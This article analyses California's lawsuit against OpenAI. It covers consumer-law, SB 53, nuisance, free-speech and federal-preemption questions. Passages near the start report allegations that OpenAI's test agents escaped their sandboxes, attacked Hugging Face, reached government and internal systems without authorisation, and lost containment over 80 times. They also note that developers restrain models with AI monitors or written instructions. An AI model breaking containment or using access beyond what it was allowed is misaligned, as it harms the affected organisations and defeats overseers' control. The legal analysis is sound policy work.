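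California relies on a pattern of incidents because an escape does not by itself prove that a sandbox was badly built, just as the 2003 flaw in Microsoft's Passport did not prove that Microsoft's security was unreasonable. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. In another incident, agents allegedly obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the state says the access to non-public data on Australian government websites happened in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI knew about that access at the time, its position in July would be similar to Wyndham's after the first break-in, when another became easier to foresee.

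### Breaking its own internal policies

California also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The paragraph containing this allegation does not identify the policies, and the allegation's legal effect depends on which ones California means.

If the state means a private instruction to staff, breaking it would not violate SB 53's duty to comply, which covers only a published framework. The instruction could still help prove deception, which is how the FTC used Eli Lilly's written policies. A policy that required live monitoring of every test would show that OpenAI's specialists thought live monitoring was necessary. If managers then dropped the monitoring to save time, they would struggle to defend a public assurance of constant oversight as an honest mistake.

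If the state means a policy that OpenAI has published, such as the *Preparedness Framework*, the same failure might also violate SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance, but not SB 53. The case may still rest on laws the caption omits, because the UCL's unlawful prong lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

### What "over 80 times" counts

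According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR noted that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

Bonta also called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office called it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But a loss of control need not be a cyberattack, and an agent that contacted a website without permission might count the same as one that broke into a company's servers. IBTimes UK pointed out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks.

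The figure also comes without the number of tests, and 80 failures in a thousand tests would suggest a much less reliable sandbox than 80 in ten million. The state may not need the failure rate for its deception claim, however. If OpenAI told the public that its tests were strictly controlled while knowing of dozens of exceptions, it would have had good reason to mention them. The dates when the incidents happened and when OpenAI discovered them would therefore be more useful to the state than the total number of failures.

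### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack to understand and address what its models were doing. It had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened safeguards across its research systems, according to The Vanguard USA. It had also created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

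Pusateri denied that OpenAI was stonewalling, saying it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information. Outsiders who have not seen the correspondence cannot tell how much of the dispute comes from actual obstruction and how much from disagreement over the subpoena's scope. A company may have legitimate reasons to redact a document that describes security weaknesses, but the state will want to know whether it could have supplied the full text confidentially.

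OpenAI is right that others have the same problem. NPR reported that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress by METR, the testing organisation, that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If nobody yet knows a reliable way to contain these models, OpenAI can argue that it did no worse than a careful developer would have, which would help it against the claim of unfair conduct.

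The argument is weaker against the deception claim. A company that shares an unsolved problem with its rivals can still mislead people by telling them it has the problem under control. The steps OpenAI took after July also can't make an earlier assurance true, though a judge could consider them when setting a penalty or ordering changes. In the statement that the Associated Press and CBS News quoted, Pusateri did not address the figure of 80 or the alleged breach of internal policies.

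### What each claim requires, and what it could cost

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each named defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Since *AMG*, the FTC could not normally win all of these remedies from a federal court in a first case.

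SB 53 offers higher penalties but fewer remedies.

| Claim | What California would have to prove | What it could get |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements under the UCL | Members of the public were likely to be deceived | Up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders and repayment |
| Unfair conduct under the UCL | The conduct fails whichever test of unfairness the judge applies | The same |
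| Public nuisance | The conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people, and its harm outweighs its social value | An order to end the nuisance |
| False statement under SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management, outside the exception for reasonable good faith | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Broken framework under SB 53 | A departure from the published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

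If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the maximum penalty under the UCL would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). Eighty violations of SB 53 could cost $80 million. But losing control of a model does not alone violate SB 53, so the state would have to connect each incident to a broken commitment in the framework, a false statement or a failure to report. One flawed sandbox might explain many of the incidents, and OpenAI could argue that the flaw was a single breach.

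The comparison changes if the court counts a separate violation for each person who saw a misleading statement. With two defendants each paying $2,500 per violation, the penalty for 200 UCL violations would equal SB 53's maximum for one violation. If a million Californians saw a false assurance about testing, the UCL maximum would be $5 billion. A judge is unlikely to impose anything close to that, but the possibility gives the state leverage in a settlement if it can show that many people saw the statement.

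The UCL also lets California avoid arguing about whether a statement concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and it applies to statements OpenAI made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more to the state than a penalty, and SB 53 does not authorise such an order. The order would still need to be precise enough to enforce. An order to "test models safely" would lead to the same dispute between experts as the FTC's order against LabMD. A requirement to keep experimental agents off the public internet, or to have staff on duty during certain tests, would be easier to check.

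The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The claim covers people whom consumer law protects poorly, such as the users of a hospital system that an escaped agent might attack. They may never have used ChatGPT or read anything OpenAI published.

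OpenAI could answer that the attacks affected particular organisations, and that fear of worse attacks on power grids or banks is not yet an injury to the community. It could also point to the social value of testing, because a developer that does not test its models for hacking ability cannot know which safeguards they need. California replies that only unsafe testing should count when that value is weighed against the harm. The court would then have to decide how much more OpenAI could have done to contain its models, which is close to the cost-benefit question in *Wyndham*.

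No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### The promises OpenAI made to the state in 2025

OpenAI has also made some of its safety promises to California in a binding agreement. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to restructure so that a for-profit company could run the business. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have complicated or perhaps stopped the plan, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware.

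The two attorneys general used that leverage to press OpenAI on safety. In a letter that September, after reports linking ChatGPT to several deaths, they wrote that OpenAI and its industry were "not where they need to be". Bonta said he would leave it to the company to work out how to make ChatGPT safer, telling the newspaper, "We're interested in the outcome."

Bonta later cleared the restructuring under an agreement that required security commitments from OpenAI. One was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by POLITICO.

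The agreement gives the state a simpler claim than consumer law does. If OpenAI broke it, California would not have to prove that the promise misled anyone, that it mattered to a customer's choice, or that there was a catastrophic risk. A developer can amend its SB 53 framework by publishing the change and a reason, but a party to a contract normally cannot drop a duty without the other side's consent. OpenAI would probably need Bonta's consent to abolish the committee.

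The commitment would still leave much of the testing method to OpenAI. The state could use minutes and dated papers to check whether the committee had reviewed a model. To challenge a review that approved weak tests, however, it would need a term in the agreement about how thorough reviews must be. A committee that reviewed models only shortly before release might also not have examined one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, because that model had not been released.

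Economic Security California, part of a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, urged Bonta to check whether the company was keeping its commitments under the agreement before it sold shares to the public. The caption of the November complaint does not list a claim for breach of contract, but the state's lawyers could add one if they found that the committee had never reviewed the models behind the attack. For that claim, they would not have to prove that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

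## Free speech and federal preemption as limits on enforcement

A developer can contest an enforcement case without disputing what it said or did. It could argue that the First Amendment protects its statements about safety. It could also argue preemption, meaning that federal law overrides the state law it allegedly broke.

### Advertising, opinion and research

The Supreme Court protects commercial speech, mainly advertising, because it informs consumers. Misleading advertising does the opposite, so under *Central Hudson* (1980) the government can ban it outright. If a developer told a bank that testers gave its model 100 attempts at each hacking task when they gave it only 10, the First Amendment would give the developer almost no protection. In comments to the FTC, Sayyed (2026) treated it as settled that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

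The developer would do better to argue that a safety framework isn't advertising. R.J. Reynolds made a similar argument about a piece it had paid to publish on a study of smoking and heart disease. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint on free-speech grounds, but the Commission reinstated it in 1988, because a paid message about a product's health effects could be commercial even if it didn't urge anyone to buy. Developers don't pay newspapers to print their frameworks, and much of a framework may discuss threats in general. But a passage about how the company tested a particular model is much closer to the Reynolds piece when sales staff repeat it.

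Research has more free-speech protection than advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug maker sued a rival over a journal article comparing their treatments for premature babies' lungs. A federal appeals court treated the article's conclusions as opinion not subject to false-advertising law, because scientists still disagreed about the question and nobody claimed that the data were invented. By that reasoning, a developer would be protected if it published a debatable conclusion that its model gives a novice little help in making a weapon, as long as it described its data and method accurately. It would lose that protection if it misreported how many attempts the testers made.

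California would face a harder First Amendment question if it applied SB 53's ban on false statements outside a commercial setting. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because a statement doesn't lose all protection just because it is false. Fraud laws survive because they target lies that cause harm or bring the liar material gain. SB 53's ban applies even if no customer saw the statement, so it lacks the link to commerce that makes false advertising easy to punish. Applying the ban to an executive's careless answer at an academic conference would test its limits. The state could respond by pointing to the act's materiality requirement and good-faith exception.

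### When a state can make a company publish information

The First Amendment also limits a state's power to make someone speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement reasonably serves the state's purpose and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio's purpose was to prevent deception, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has also accepted public health as a purpose.

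The Supreme Court refused to apply this lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that the test did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. It also ruled against a notice for unlicensed centres, because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it.

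If *Zauderer* doesn't apply, the state has to justify the law more fully. For commercial speech, it must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest without restricting more speech than necessary. For other speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it.

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to tell the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in *X Corp. v. Bonta* and held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies express views on politically charged questions and did more than inform customers about a sale. California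 settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has so far failed with a similar challenge to AB 2013. That law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information. In a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

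In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He concluded that the law probably compelled only commercial speech, because the disclosures help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' views by targeting their data, but Bernal found no support for that in the law's wording. He also faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

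xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's position and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

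### Would SB 53's publication duty survive?

California could defend SB 53 much as it has defended AB 2013. A framework describes the developer's own practices in words the developer chooses, and business customers can use it to compare suppliers. Whether a company employs outside testers is a fact about the company. The developer can also redact trade secrets, which reduces the burden of disclosure.

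A developer's best reply would rely on *X Corp.*, because the legislature chose a contested subject, catastrophic risk, and made companies explain their approach to it. People disagree about whether an AI model could escape human control, and a threshold for that danger depends partly on opinion. SB 53 is also meant to inform officials and the public as much as buyers, so its link to a sale is weaker than AB 2013's.

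The social media companies in *X Corp.* had to take positions on their users' political speech, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose how they test and secure a hazardous product. The duties to report test results and the use of outside evaluators therefore look fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, but the duty to describe thresholds is more vulnerable. Under strict scrutiny, California would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but a developer could argue that confidential reports to the state would serve that interest without forcing developers to publish anything.

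A developer could bring this challenge without waiting to be accused. California had not enforced AB 2013 against xAI but had declined to rule it out, and Bernal held that this made the threat of enforcement credible enough for the company to sue, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

### Does it matter that California compelled the promise?

A company chooses whether to advertise its testing, but a large developer in California has to publish a framework. The developer could therefore complain that the state forces it to make promises and then fines it for breaking them.

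The free-speech complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the developer still decides what to promise. A fine for skipping a test also punishes the company's conduct, regardless of what it wrote. California could probably order every developer to allow 100 attempts per task when testing a model without raising a serious free-speech question, just as governments order car makers to run crash tests. Letting each developer choose its own number is a milder version of the same regulation. Cities similarly require builders to submit plans and penalise them for departing from those plans. A legal duty to make a statement doesn't excuse lying in it either. For example, people have to file tax returns, and the government can punish them for filing false ones.

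The difference would matter more if a court struck down the duty to publish. SB 53 puts the duties to write, comply with and publish a framework in the same sentence, so a court might strike down all three. If a developer then kept its framework online by choice, California could no longer fine it for departing from the framework, but the state and the FTC could still challenge false claims in it. A judge concerned about compelled speech might also leave the law intact but prefer the narrow reading of "comply with", which binds a developer only to its commitments.

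### What the December 2025 executive order asked for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI separately. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. This standard would overlap with SB 53 more than the other measures would, but the FCC would need authority from Congress to impose it.

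The administration also opposes state laws that resemble SB 53. In February 2026, a White House office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which used SB 53's computing threshold, died in the Utah Senate.

The order gave the FTC until 11 March to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The agency missed that date. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was still a proposal at the end of November.

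The FTC reasons that AI companies lead people to expect the most accurate answer a system can give. A company might therefore deceive its customers if it secretly steered answers towards another goal, and complying with a state law would not excuse it. The FTC says a state law requiring such conduct would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its main example of such a law is Colorado's, on discrimination by AI systems. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) notes that a company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough.

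This theory gives developers little help against SB 53, which doesn't require their models to give particular answers. They can publish a framework, follow it and still be honest with customers. A filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent changes a model's output, but few customers would feel deceived, and the developer can disclose the filter.

In a letter sent by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), California, 19 other states and the District of Columbia urged the FTC to drop the proposal. But they agreed with the agency that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements and that the law can hold companies to them.

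### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order mainly tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. The president can't use an executive order to cancel a state statute unless the Constitution or Congress has given him that power. Agencies can override state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to them, according to a 1986 Supreme Court decision quoted in the states' letter to the FTC.

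Jung (2026) explains in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that Congress can override state law expressly, or by regulating a whole field, such as nuclear safety, so fully that it leaves no room for the states. The FTC Act does neither. Federal law also overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, but courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless that purpose was clear. Jung argues that the FTC would have to issue a formal rule to override state law, which takes much longer than issuing a policy statement. Arnold & Porter adds that the agency might call a state law an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5, even if companies could obey both.

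The Justice Department can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the state law violates a federal statute or the Constitution. It might argue that California is burdening business in other states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled.

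### What Congress might displace

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in June two House members proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

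The same two members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Much of SB 53 covers those subjects. A court might have to decide whether "new" obligations exclude those already in force or include any that the federal act doesn't impose.

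In November, Trahan released an outline for a federal law that would preserve state laws offering more protection. SB 53 could be hard to classify under that test. If Congress required audits but set no penalty for companies that break their own safety frameworks, California's law would be weaker on audits but stronger on penalties.

Developers don't all agree on state AI regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one national approach and warned that differing state rules could be especially costly for small companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed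 to override a presidential veto on their own.

General consumer statutes are harder to displace than SB 53. They require much the same honesty as Section 5, so a company can easily obey both, and the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves generally applicable law. In tobacco law, Congress barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising, but the Supreme Court in *Altria v. Good* (2008) still let smokers sue under Maine's consumer statute over the word "light", because the statute imposed a general duty not to deceive. If Congress overrode SB 53, California could still sue over a false testing claim, though it could no longer base an "unlawful" claim under the UCL on a breach of SB 53.

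Congress can preempt even general state laws if it words the preemption clause broadly enough. It barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that this stopped state attorneys general from using consumer law against misleading fare advertisements. Three years later, in *American Airlines v. Wolens*, the Court let frequent flyers sue American for breach of contract over changes to their rewards, because the airline had imposed those contract obligations on itself.

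A developer's SB 53 framework would fit that exception poorly because, although the developer wrote the words, the state required it to publish and follow them. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI is more like a contract, so it might survive a federal law broad enough to displace both SB 53 and the UCL. OpenAI could still argue that its promises amount to regulation because the state used its power over the restructuring to obtain them.
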